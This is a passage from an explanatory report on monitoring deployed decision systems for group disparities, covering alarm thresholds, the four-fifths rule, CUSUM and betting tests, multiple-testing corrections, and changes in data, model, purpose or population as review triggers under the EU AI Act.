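| Slope between neighbourhoods | Old values | New values | Change |
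|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.12 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.13 |

If the old values in the southern suburbs had still produced the 2017 slope of −0.23, the same new values would have been an improvement of 0.15.

The market also slowed at a bad time. In the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods, prices rose by 24 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2022, but by only 4 percent in 2023, less than in the most expensive fifth. The model valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, so its values were highest relative to sale prices where prices had been rising fastest, mostly in cheap areas. In Chicago, cheap neighbourhoods kept gaining value after the 2021 reassessment, so the same model undervalued them, which reduced the measured disparity. Some of the model's success there may therefore have been due to good timing.

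The new values did not make the overall figures more accurate either. A reassessment in 2020, before the new model, had already cut the average error in the southern suburbs from 35.7 to 26.7 percent, and in 2023 it was still 26.7 percent. The 2023 values were more accurate than the 2020 ones in every price band, but the average stayed the same because the cheapest neighbourhoods, where errors are largest, had grown from 21 to 28 percent of sales.

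This account is strongest for differences between neighbourhoods. Among homes in the same neighbourhood, the southern slope was still about −0.7 and the new model barely changed it, whereas the Chicago reform moved it from −0.70 to −0.55. Liu does not claim to know why. The county's own model predictions are not public, so Liu built substitutes from its published data. A flexible model of the same type as the county's did about as well as a simple one from 2019 to 2022, but its average error was 0.7 percentage points higher in 2023, when the price trend broke. That is consistent with a flexible model following a recent trend too closely, but the substitutes lack some of the county's data and later adjustments.

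The model would have seemed a major advance in fairness to anyone who evaluated only the 2021 launch, and useless to anyone who evaluated only the 2023 launch. An organisation replacing a model can partly avoid this mistake by comparing the old and new outputs on the same recent cases, and by checking how much the gap had already changed since the old model's launch.

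## Setting alarm thresholds on group metrics

Gaps between groups move a little every month even when nothing is wrong, so an organisation has to decide in advance how large a movement calls for a review. If the threshold is too low, reviewers spend their time on false alarms and learn to ignore them. If it is too high, harm continues through a longer detection delay, which is the time, or the number of cases, between a real change and the alarm.

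Setting any threshold also means deciding how large a gap has to be to matter and how sure the organisation wants to be that the gap isn't due to chance. These two judgements are easy to confuse. How much a gap matters depends on what the system does to people, while certainty depends mostly on the number of cases. A gap of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically certain and still unimportant if there are millions of cases, whereas a 20-point gap in only thirty cases could be the result of a serious failure or of chance.

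Dolin and colleagues, who made the case in June 2025 for monitoring digital health tools with explicit guarantees on error rates, keep the two judgements apart. Their test raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that

M₀ − M₁ > τ

Here M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest clinically tolerable drop. The permitted error rate is a separate choice. Another version compares M₁ with a fixed minimum, which is necessary for a group the system served badly from the start, because performance for that group may never drop.

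### Fixed limits and the four-fifths rule

The simplest threshold is a single number for every group in every month. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), which describes a monitoring service, gives 5 to 10 percentage points as the typical limit for a gap in selection rates.

The best-known fixed limit is a ratio, the four-fifths rule. Four US agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of their guidelines on how employers select staff, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. One of the four was the federal regulator for job discrimination, the EEOC (2024), whose regulations compare each group with the most successful one:

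ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Federal agencies generally regard a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how adverse impact law may apply to selection tools that use AI.

When groups are small, the ratio mostly reflects chance. Suppose an unbiased employer hires half of all applicants on average, and 20 people apply from each of two groups. In about 46 percent of such hiring rounds, chance alone will put one group's hiring rate below four-fifths of the other's. A single decision can also change the result. If the employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.7, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which passes.

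In large samples, the four-fifths rule can miss a gap that is clearly not due to chance. If an employer hires 50 percent of 100,000 male applicants and 42 percent of 100,000 female applicants, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the rule's 0.8 threshold. Yet the gap is more than 30 times its standard error, and 8,000 fewer women are hired. Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because with this many applicants they would flag even a difference between 50 and 49.5 percent.

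The regulation allows for both problems. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. In that case, agencies can look at a longer period or the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. A dashboard that applies only the 0.8 limit leaves out these exceptions.

The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. After the update in the benefits example, the system wrongly flagged 3 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, so people in group B were almost seven times as likely to be wrongly flagged. But if the analyst counts the people who were not wrongly flagged, the shares are 97 and 80 percent, and their ratio of 0.82 passes.

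Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, note that courts use tests like the four-fifths rule in retrospect, to decide whether a practice warrants further scrutiny. Developers who adopt these tests as fairness metrics use them as targets while building a model. They could adjust a hiring model until the ratio of the groups' selection rates reached 0.81 without finding out why the rates differed.

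The rule's legal standing has weakened. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The federal personnel agency, OPM, then removed them from its own regulations, though NT Lakis considers the practical effect on private employers limited. The EEOC also plans to rescind them. National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. An organisation can still use the ratio as an internal limit, but its statistical defects remain.

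### How many cases a small group needs

In the benefits example, the update raised group B's rate of wrongful flags from 14 to 20 percent. How soon a monitor can detect this depends on the size of the group. If the true rate is p and the office handles n of the group's cases in a month, the observed rate typically differs from p by one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the observed rate is more than three standard errors above its old level, here 14 percent. With 1,000 cases a month, three standard errors are about 3.3 points, so the limit is 17.3 percent and a rise to 20 percent will almost certainly trigger the alarm within a month. With 50 cases a month, three standard errors are about 15 points, so the limit is almost 29 percent and a month with a rate of 20 percent would not trigger it.

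The office could instead collect cases until it has enough for a single test. The number it needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, is about

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For a rise from 14 to 20 percent, the formula gives about 290 cases, which take nearly six months to collect at 50 a month. A rise half that size, to 17 percent, would need about 1,100 cases and almost two years. The formula assumes that the office knows the old rate exactly and learns at once whether each flag was wrong, so delayed outcomes add to the wait.

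A monitor for a small group can therefore stay silent because nothing has changed or because it has too little data, and a green light on a dashboard doesn't distinguish the two. A confidence interval is more informative. If the system wrongly flagged 7 of 50 people this month, the observed rate is exactly the old 14 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 26 percent, so the data are compatible with both no change and the full harm of the update.

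Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, propose printing the smallest gap a test could reliably detect next to every result. They audited models that predict 16 diseases in synthetic patients, using the larger of two gaps between groups, in true positive rates or in false positive rates. Their formula for the smallest detectable gap is

MDE = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n⁺)

Here n⁺ is the number of people in the smallest group who actually have the disease, and p is a reference rate of 30 percent. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so the lack of significant gaps was not evidence that the models treated age groups alike. For 12 of the 15 patient characteristics tested, the observed gap was too small for the test to detect reliably.

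Even samples of 1,000 people can be too small. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* computed a gap in selection rates on census income data in batches of that size, and the confidence intervals were 7 to 11 points wide, about as wide as the typical limits. Each batch produced either no alerts or one. The paper attributes this difference to genuine variation, but the batches came from one fixed dataset, so chance could also explain it.

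### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A single test at the 5 percent level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. Running the test on new data every month raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 46 percent within a year and 84 percent within three years. Retesting all the data collected so far raises it more slowly, to about 19 percent after ten checks.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees a monitor might offer. A pointwise guarantee limits the chance of an error at each moment, and a uniform guarantee limits the chance of ever making an error. A monitor with only a pointwise guarantee will almost surely make an error if it runs long enough.

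One way to limit false alarms from repeated checks is to make each test stricter than the last. If the permitted false alarm rate halves with every batch of data, the total chance of a false alarm can never exceed the original 5 percent. But by the tenth batch the permitted rate is only 0.005 percent, so the test will miss all but the largest changes. The methods below handle repeated checks better. Control charts and CUSUM set how often false alarms happen, while betting tests limit the chance that one ever happens.

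### Control charts and CUSUM

Control charts come from factory quality control. The analyst plots a metric at regular intervals and raises an alarm when it crosses a line:

upper limit = p₀ + 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

For group B with 1,000 cases a month, this works very well. The chart has a 98 percent chance of detecting the update's effect in the first month, and false alarms should be decades apart. The office could also chart the gap between the groups, using

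SE of the gap = √(p_A(1 − p_A) / n_A + p_B(1 − p_B) / n_B)

The limit barely changes because group A is so large. But part of the change in the gap would come from group A's improvement, so the office should also chart group B's own rate.

With 50 cases a month, the chart has only a 6 percent chance of an alarm in any month after the update. It tests each month separately, so five slightly bad months in a row never trigger it, although together they are strong evidence.

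CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up these small deviations. Each month, the analyst updates a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (S_t − μ₀) − κ)

S_t is this month's value of the metric, μ₀ is its normal value, and κ is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The total, C_t, can't fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't offset a later bad one. The alarm sounds when C_t reaches a threshold, h.

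Group B, with 50 cases a month, normally has seven wrongful flags. Suppose the allowance is two more and the alarm threshold is six. Each month, the analyst adds the number of wrongful flags to a running total and subtracts nine, the normal seven plus the allowance. Months with 12, 11 and 10 wrongful flags bring the total to 3, 5 and 6, so the alarm sounds in the third month. None of these months would have crossed the three-standard-error limit, which requires 15 wrongful flags.

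The table compares this CUSUM with three versions of the chart. The figures are exact calculations for 50 cases a month and a rise from 14 to 20 percent.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more wrongful flags in a month | 25 months | 3.5 months |
| 14 or more | 11 years | 9 months |
| 15 or more (three standard errors) | 31 years | 16 months |
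| CUSUM | 10 years | 5.4 months |

CUSUM produces false alarms about as rarely as the chart with a limit of 14 but detects the rise almost four months sooner. This advantage applies to small, lasting changes. A simple chart detects a sudden large jump about as fast and is easier to explain.

### Betting that a system is unfair

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a sceptic who bets repeatedly that a system treats two groups differently. This is the betting test described earlier for complaints, applied to the system's decisions. The sceptic's wealth starts at 1 and changes with each pair of cases, one from each group:

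new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (Y_B − Y_A)]

In the benefits example, Y_B is 1 if the system wrongly flagged the person from group B and 0 otherwise, and Y_A is defined the same way for group A. The stake, λ, depends only on earlier results, as in the complaints test, but here it can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, so the sceptic can bet in either direction.

The alarm sounds when the sceptic's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, so the threshold is 20 for α = 5 percent. If the groups have equal rates, the sceptic cannot profit on average, and Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, however often anyone checks.

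This version is too strict for most uses, because it tests for any gap at all. In the benefits example, the gap was already 10 points before the update, so the alarm would have sounded then. Chugg and colleagues therefore describe a version with a tolerated gap, ε:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (Y_B − Y_A − ε)]

The sceptic splits the starting money between this bet and a matching one on group A, so each must grow by a factor of 2/α, or 40. If ε is 10 points and the stake stays at 0.4, each pair multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 1.36 when the system wrongly flags only the person from group B, by 0.56 when it wrongly flags only the person from group A, and by 0.96 otherwise. After the update, wealth typically grows by about 1.4 percent per pair and reaches the threshold after about 270 pairs. That takes about eight days with 1,000 group B cases a month, and more than five months with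 50. An algorithm that has to learn the best stake would usually need longer.

If Δ is the true gap, the average number of pairs before an alarm grows at most in proportion to

[1 / (Δ − ε)²] × log(1 / [α(Δ − ε)²])

When the gap exceeds the tolerated level by half as much, the test needs a little more than four times as many cases. A much stricter α adds relatively few cases, because α appears only inside the logarithm.

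The guarantee holds even if the model or the population changes, as long as the gap stays within the tolerated level. But the test may miss a gap that opens temporarily and then closes. It also requires the auditor to see enough decisions. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) addresses this problem with sequential tests for auditors who can make only a limited number of queries.

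### Many overlapping subgroups

If the benefits office tests 40 subgroups at the 5 percent level, it should expect two false alarms each time. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each test here would use a 0.125 percent level. This protects the office from false alarms but makes it slower to detect changes in small groups. For group B, the number of cases needed to detect the rise grows from 290 to about 590. At 50 cases a month, detection would take a year instead of six months.

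The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Roy and colleagues use, is less severe. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real gap.) The analyst then finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / number of tests) × permitted share

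and flags the first k groups. With 40 groups and a permitted share of 5 percent, a single flagged group needs a p-value of 0.125 percent, but ten groups can all be flagged if each has a p-value of 1.25 percent or less.

Subgroups also overlap, so a fault that affects older women can set off the alarms for older women, women and older people. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods designed for many simultaneous monitors, such as e-BH, which can use the wealth from betting tests. It flags k groups if each has a wealth of at least the total number of groups divided by kα. With 40 groups and an α of 5 percent, a single group needs a wealth of 800 to be flagged, but two groups need only 400 each. The error guarantee holds however much the groups overlap.

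An office can divide its permitted error unequally among groups, as long as it chooses the split before looking at the results. For example, it could allot 0.8 percent to each of the five groups it has most reason to worry about and share the remaining 1 percent among the other 35.

Pooling is another way to get more from sparse data. The office can combine several months, at the cost of a longer delay, or pull a small group's rate towards an expected value:

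smoothed rate = (wrongful flags + k × expected rate) / (cases + k)

The weight k is the number of imaginary cases that the expected rate counts for. Suppose group B's rate of wrongful flags was 14 percent, the system now wrongly flags 10 of 50 people in the group (20 percent), and k is 50. Smoothing towards the overall rate of 5 percent gives 12.5 percent, which hides the rise. Smoothing towards group B's own earlier rate gives 17 percent, so the rise is still visible. Smoothing towards the overall average removes some noise, but it also assumes that the small group is like everyone else, which is what the monitoring is meant to check.

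The worst-hit group may be one that nobody listed. Dolin and colleagues treat the search for it as an optimisation problem: among all groups with at least r members, find the one for which the system's performance has fallen most since launch. With five features of three values each, there are 1,023 possible subgroups, and the worst of them will look bad by chance alone. The office should therefore search in one set of cases and test the group it finds on new ones. The minimum size, r, can also hide results for smaller groups. With a minimum of 500, the service in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* suppressed the results for a group of 488 people.

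The largest gaps that Roy and colleagues reported, averaging 70 points, were between combinations of race and insurance status. The smallest of these combinations contained on average only three patients with the disease. The researchers had not planned tests for combinations, so they did not claim these gaps as findings.

Dolin and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no list of groups. It compares the joint pattern of patients' characteristics and the model's correct and incorrect predictions before and after launch. The test can reveal errors concentrating in one part of the population while overall accuracy stays the same, but someone still has to work out who is affected. They consider both that step and detecting gradual decline from limited data to be open problems.

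### How the alarms performed in trials

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations and old datasets. Roy and colleagues tested CUSUM on 48 simulated runs, one for each of 16 diseases in three randomly generated patient populations. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. From the twentieth window, they made the model increasingly likely to miss disease in patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. They based the alarm threshold on the standard deviation of the gap during eight normal windows.

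| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.46 windows (about 1,800 patients) | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.50 windows (3,000 patients) | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.87 windows (about 3,400 patients) | 11 | 52 windows |

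The delays make detection look faster than it was, because they leave out the shifts that the monitor never detected. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The population with most of the missed shifts had the noisiest gap before the change, so the formula gave it the highest threshold even though its shifts were the hardest to detect. A hospital that copies another hospital's threshold could therefore get very different results. Roy and colleagues recommend no default threshold and advise choosing a target rate of false alarms, calibrating the threshold on local data, and recalibrating when the population changes.

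*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* ran CUSUM on 21 combinations of model and dataset. CUSUM flagged nine almost immediately, because their gaps were above the conventional limit of 0.1 from the start. It flagged another five at seven or eight steps into a simulated shift, and never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 but didn't stay above the limit long enough for the accumulated excess to trigger an alarm. The study's design set the size of each shift, so these counts show how the monitor behaves, not how often real systems deteriorate.

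Chugg and colleagues replayed datasets on credit default, US incomes and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far more false alarms than its nominal level allowed. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and was almost always the fastest at any given false-alarm rate. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, the betting test still stayed within its limit, but the test that halved its permitted error with each batch sometimes exceeded its limit.

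*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to live monitoring, and it uses the simplest kind of threshold. An analyst can write an alarm in one line, for example to warn whenever two groups' false positive rates differ by more than ε. The tool can compute rates over the whole history or a moving window, and can smooth them when data are scarce. The researchers applied it to the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025, which Google must report to a public EU database. Software made more than 90 percent of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80 percent on weekdays and approached 100 percent at weekends.

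These are real decisions, and the researchers suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators. But the metric only shows how Google made the decisions, so it can't tell us whether they were wrong. The example also shows a weakness of fixed limits on daily data. A 10-point limit on the gap between German and Italian would set off alarms on many weekdays but never at weekends, so a weekly window would suit this comparison better.

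None of these trials connected an alarm to a working decision system and measured how much sooner it exposed harm. Hospitals and other organisations can rely on the mathematics of false alarms where its assumptions hold, but they have little evidence of how long detection takes in practice. Dolin and colleagues likewise argue from principle for statistically valid monitoring, and their argument excludes chatbots and other generative systems.

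### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Once an organisation knows how often each rule gives a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real change, it can compare their costs:

expected monthly cost = R / T + c × D × H

R is the cost of a needless review, T is the average number of months between false alarms, and c is the chance of a harmful change in any month. D is the average delay in months, and H is the harm done in each month of delay.

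For group B with 50 cases a month, the update adds three wrongful flags a month, so H is three wrongful investigations. Suppose a harmful change of this size happens once every two years, so c is 1/24. The table gives the expected monthly loss under each rule, in wrongful investigations, for three possible values of the loss from a needless review.

| Alarm rule | Review costs as much as 2 | Review costs as much as 50 | Review costs as much as 500 |
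|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more wrongful flags | **0.5** | 2.4 | 20.5 |
| 14 or more | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 15 or more | 2.1 | 2.2 | **3.4** |
| CUSUM | 0.7 | **1.1** | 4.7 |

The most sensitive rule is best if a needless review is less bad than about eight wrongful investigations, and the three-standard-error limit is best if a needless review is worse than about 260. CUSUM is best in between, so the office can choose well with a rough estimate of how the two harms compare. If harmful changes came every six months, the most sensitive rule would be best as long as a needless review was no worse than about 30 wrongful investigations.

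The harm from delaying a review by a month varies greatly between systems. Roy and colleagues cite research on septic shock in which each hour's delay in effective treatment was associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6 percent. If a warning system starts missing sepsis in one group of patients, even an expensive review is worth triggering on weak evidence. If a content recommender shows one group's posts slightly less often, the review can usually wait for more data.

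The people who set the threshold pay for the reviews, while group B is harmed by delay, so a manager has an incentive to overestimate R and underestimate H. If the office writes both numbers down, someone who represents the affected population can challenge them. The office can also reduce R. If a caseworker can rule out most false alarms by rereading a dozen files, a needless first check might count as only two wrongful investigations instead of 50, and the office could use the most sensitive rule in the table.

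## Changes in data, model, purpose or population as review triggers

A change in the data a system receives, the model, the purpose it serves or the population it affects can trigger a review. An alarm on a group metric can go off only after enough cases accumulate. In the benefits example, group B has 50 cases a month and would take nearly six months to produce enough to reveal the harmful update, yet the office knew about the update on the day its staff installed it. A review triggered by the change itself can start before the change harms anyone and requires no outcome labels, but only if someone notices the change and knows that it matters. Gaps between groups can also move when nobody has touched the system, as they did in Cook County.

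### New, altered or shifted data

The benefits office might connect a new source of data, such as employers' payroll records. Another department might change a field, for example by recording unanswered questions about savings as zero instead of blank, so that people who skipped the question appear to have no savings. Or the fields may stay the same while applicants' answers change.

A log of data sources will reveal a new source, and automatic checks on each field's format, range and share of blanks will catch many alterations. To detect shifted answers, an analyst compares the current distribution of each input with its distribution at launch. Credit-scoring teams commonly use the population stability index (PSI):

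PSI = sum over all categories of (share now − share at launch) × ln(share now / share at launch)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

Suppose one input is whether an applicant's income varies from month to month. At launch, this was true of 20 percent of each group. A company that employs many people in group B then moves its staff to variable hours, and the share in group B rises to 60 percent. The share stays at 20 percent in group A, which makes up 90 percent of applicants.

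| | At launch | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants: income varies | 20% | 24% | 0.007 |
| All applicants: income is steady | 80% | 76% | 0.002 |
| Group B: income varies | 20% | 60% | 0.439 |
| Group B: income is steady | 80% | 40% | 0.277 |

The population stability index (PSI) is 0.72 for group B but 0.01 for all applicants, which is too low to prompt an investigation. The office should therefore compute it for each subgroup. Small groups need longer monitoring periods or fewer categories, because with 50 cases spread evenly over ten categories, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.2.

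A high PSI does not prove harm, because the system may handle variable incomes correctly. Reviewers can reasonably start by checking a sample of recent decisions from the group whose data shifted. Before a new data source or an altered field goes live, the office should rerun its group comparisons on past cases, with and without the change.

The PSI cannot detect a change in what the data mean, such as one caused by a change in the city's rules on savings. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) note in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that fixing this kind of drift typically requires labelled data and is costly. The office can learn about a rule change more easily from the people who make the rules than from the data, so it can treat every such change as a review trigger.

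### Retraining, new settings and supplier updates

Even routine retraining produces a different model each time. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained language models to detect made-up answers. They ran each of 36 training set-ups 59 times and changed only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. In one set-up, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than guessing. A failed detector may flag nothing, which looks the same as there being no made-up answers to flag. They also surveyed the documentation of 300 published models and found no failure rate for any of them.

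Choi and colleagues cite research in which training runs produced models with similar accuracy but different patterns of error across demographic groups. A team that retrains every month therefore has to test each new model by subgroup, even if only the data changed.

A new cut-off can matter as much as a new model. Suppose the benefits office lowers the score at which it flags an application from 60 to 50, and 300 of group A's 9,000 applicants and 100 of group B's 1,000 have scores in between. The office would then flag about another 3 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. It can work this out in advance from last month's scores, but it would still have to review some of those 400 cases to learn how many of the new flags are wrong.

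Changes to a system's settings or instructions are easy to overlook because the version number stays the same. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a personnel department that lowers a hiring tool's shortlist cut-off on the supplier's settings page, without altering code or training data. Rewriting a chatbot's standing instructions is similar, and calls for replaying a fixed set of requests in each language the chatbot serves.

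The effort a change takes is a poor guide to its importance. Afdideh and colleagues list 48 techniques for adapting a trained model and cite an argument against the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which use a threshold of one-third of the original training computation to identify major modifications. Some techniques, such as editing individual facts stored in a model, can substantially alter its behaviour with almost no computation.

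A supplier's unannounced update is the hardest model change for a deployer to notice. To detect one, the deployer can send the system the same test cases every week. If a scoring system gives a different score to an identical application, something has changed. A chatbot's answers vary even without an update, so the deployer has to compare rates, such as the share of refusals in each language. A contract can also require the supplier to announce updates. Schnurr finds that the EU's AI Act largely does not specify how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications.

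An update to one system can also cause problems in another that hasn't changed. In one of Schnurr's invented examples, a hospital uses one supplier's tool to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another supplier's tool to warn of deterioration afterwards. The second tool uses the first one's risk estimate to decide how sensitive its warnings should be. The first supplier releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second tool now receives a different range of estimates from the one it was tested on, and its warnings may get worse. The hospital has to retest the two tools together, since neither supplier is likely to see how the whole system works.

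Even a well-tested update can surprise users. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title term for situations in which expert users cannot tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. They describe a hypothetical tool that advises emergency doctors whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. Eight months after the tool enters use, a software upgrade to the hospitals' scanners shifts the data, and the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often than before.

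Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the change follows the tool's advice not to transfer a patient, who then gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a short notice on the tool's screen stating which recommendations may differ and for which patients, with fuller records for auditors. The example is a thought experiment, and they have not tested whether such notices lead to better decisions. Still, the overall figures in the example had improved, which shows why a review has to compare versions by subgroup.

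### A score put to a new use

Suppose the benefits office builds a score to find people who are probably entitled to help they have not claimed, and sends letters to those with high scores. A few years later, it starts refusing applications with low scores. The data, model and population may all be unchanged, so the metrics stay the same. But the harm from a wrongly low score has grown from missing a letter to losing an income.

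In 2016, ProPublica reported on a Wisconsin judge who used COMPAS, the tool for scoring criminal defendants discussed earlier, in sentencing a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge rejected a plea deal of a year in county jail, cited the man's scores, and sentenced him to two years in prison. Tim Brennan, one of the tool's creators, later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and that his aim had been to reduce crime, not to punish. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence in the first place without COMPAS. Brennan also testified that he had gradually become more open to the tool's use in courts. A tool's intended purpose can therefore become vague for its provider as well as its deployer.

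Technical monitoring is a poor way to detect that a system is being used for a new purpose. Access logs that show a new department requesting scores, changes to the organisation's decision letters, and appeals that mention the score are more likely to reveal it. The organisation can also keep a list of the decisions each score is allowed to influence and require approval for any addition.

A new purpose calls for the most retesting, because the old tests may have measured the wrong thing for that purpose. When the office used the score to decide who got letters, it would have checked how many entitled people the score missed in each group. Before using the score to refuse anyone, it would have to decide again which harm matters, which metric measures it and how large a gap between groups is tolerable.

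A system's purpose often changes through habit, without anyone deciding to change it. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates systematically. They still rank the candidates themselves, but the assistant now influences who gets hired, and nobody has tested it for that use.

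### A different population

The affected population can change because an organisation takes a system into a new region, age group or language, or it can change by itself. Suppose group B grows from 10 to 30 percent of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly cases, while the system still wrongly flags 4 percent of group A and 14 percent of group B, as it did before the update.

| | Group B is 10% of cases | Group B is 30% of cases |
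|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged in group A | 360 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged in group B | 140 | 420 |
| Wrongly flagged in total | 500 | 700 |
| Gap | 10 points | 10 points |

Three times as many people in group B now face a wrongful investigation, but neither an alarm on the gap nor one on group B's own rate goes off. The overall rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, but the office learns this only after investigators have closed the cases. The office can see the mix of applicants immediately, and the population stability index (PSI) for group membership is 0.27, which counts as a large change.

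The office already knows the error rate for each group, so it does not need to retest the model from scratch. It needs to reconsider whether the 10-point gap it accepted when group B was small is still acceptable, and whether it has enough staff to handle appeals. It does need new tests for a group that was absent from the original ones. For example, if the office starts to accept applications in a new language, it has no error rate for those applicants and should test the system on a sample of their applications before relying on it.

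Organisations miss population changes when they have no group data or record newcomers as "other". They also miss them because the people who decide to expand a service are often not the people who test it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer extends a hiring tool from entry-level shop jobs to every job it advertises. The expansion adds no data or features, so the retailer's engineers might never hear about it.

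Sometimes the population changes within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied a widely used model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first Covid-19 case:

| Weeks from first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
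|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Between the first and last rows, alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

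One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still slightly lower than usual, but the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise. With hindsight, a trigger set at 1.5 times the usual share would have fired in the second week. In the benefits example, the number of people harmed rose while the rates stayed the same, so a monitor needs to track both counts and rates.

The study by Wong and colleagues is evidence that a new population can quickly overload a system's users. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy or compare groups of patients, and sicker patients should set off more alerts, so the study does not show that the model became less accurate or less fair.

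### What EU law treats as a substantial change

The heaviest legal consequence of a change comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as hiring software. In this assessment, which is also required before launch, the provider must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. These duties will start on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

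In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a substantial modification is a change after launch that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or modify its intended purpose. An uneven effect might meet this second condition, since Schnurr's examples of changes that could affect compliance include retraining on new data that alters accuracy across subgroups.

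Beyond the clear cases, the line is uncertain. If the retailer also used its hiring tool to assess existing staff for promotion, fed it attendance records and added video analysis, Schnurr thinks that would probably be a substantial modification. He considers it unclear whether any of these would be, taken alone:

- using the tool for every job instead of entry-level jobs
- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications
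- lowering the shortlist cut-off
- a supplier's replacement of the underlying language model

The Commission had still to publish guidelines on the question when he wrote in June 2026.

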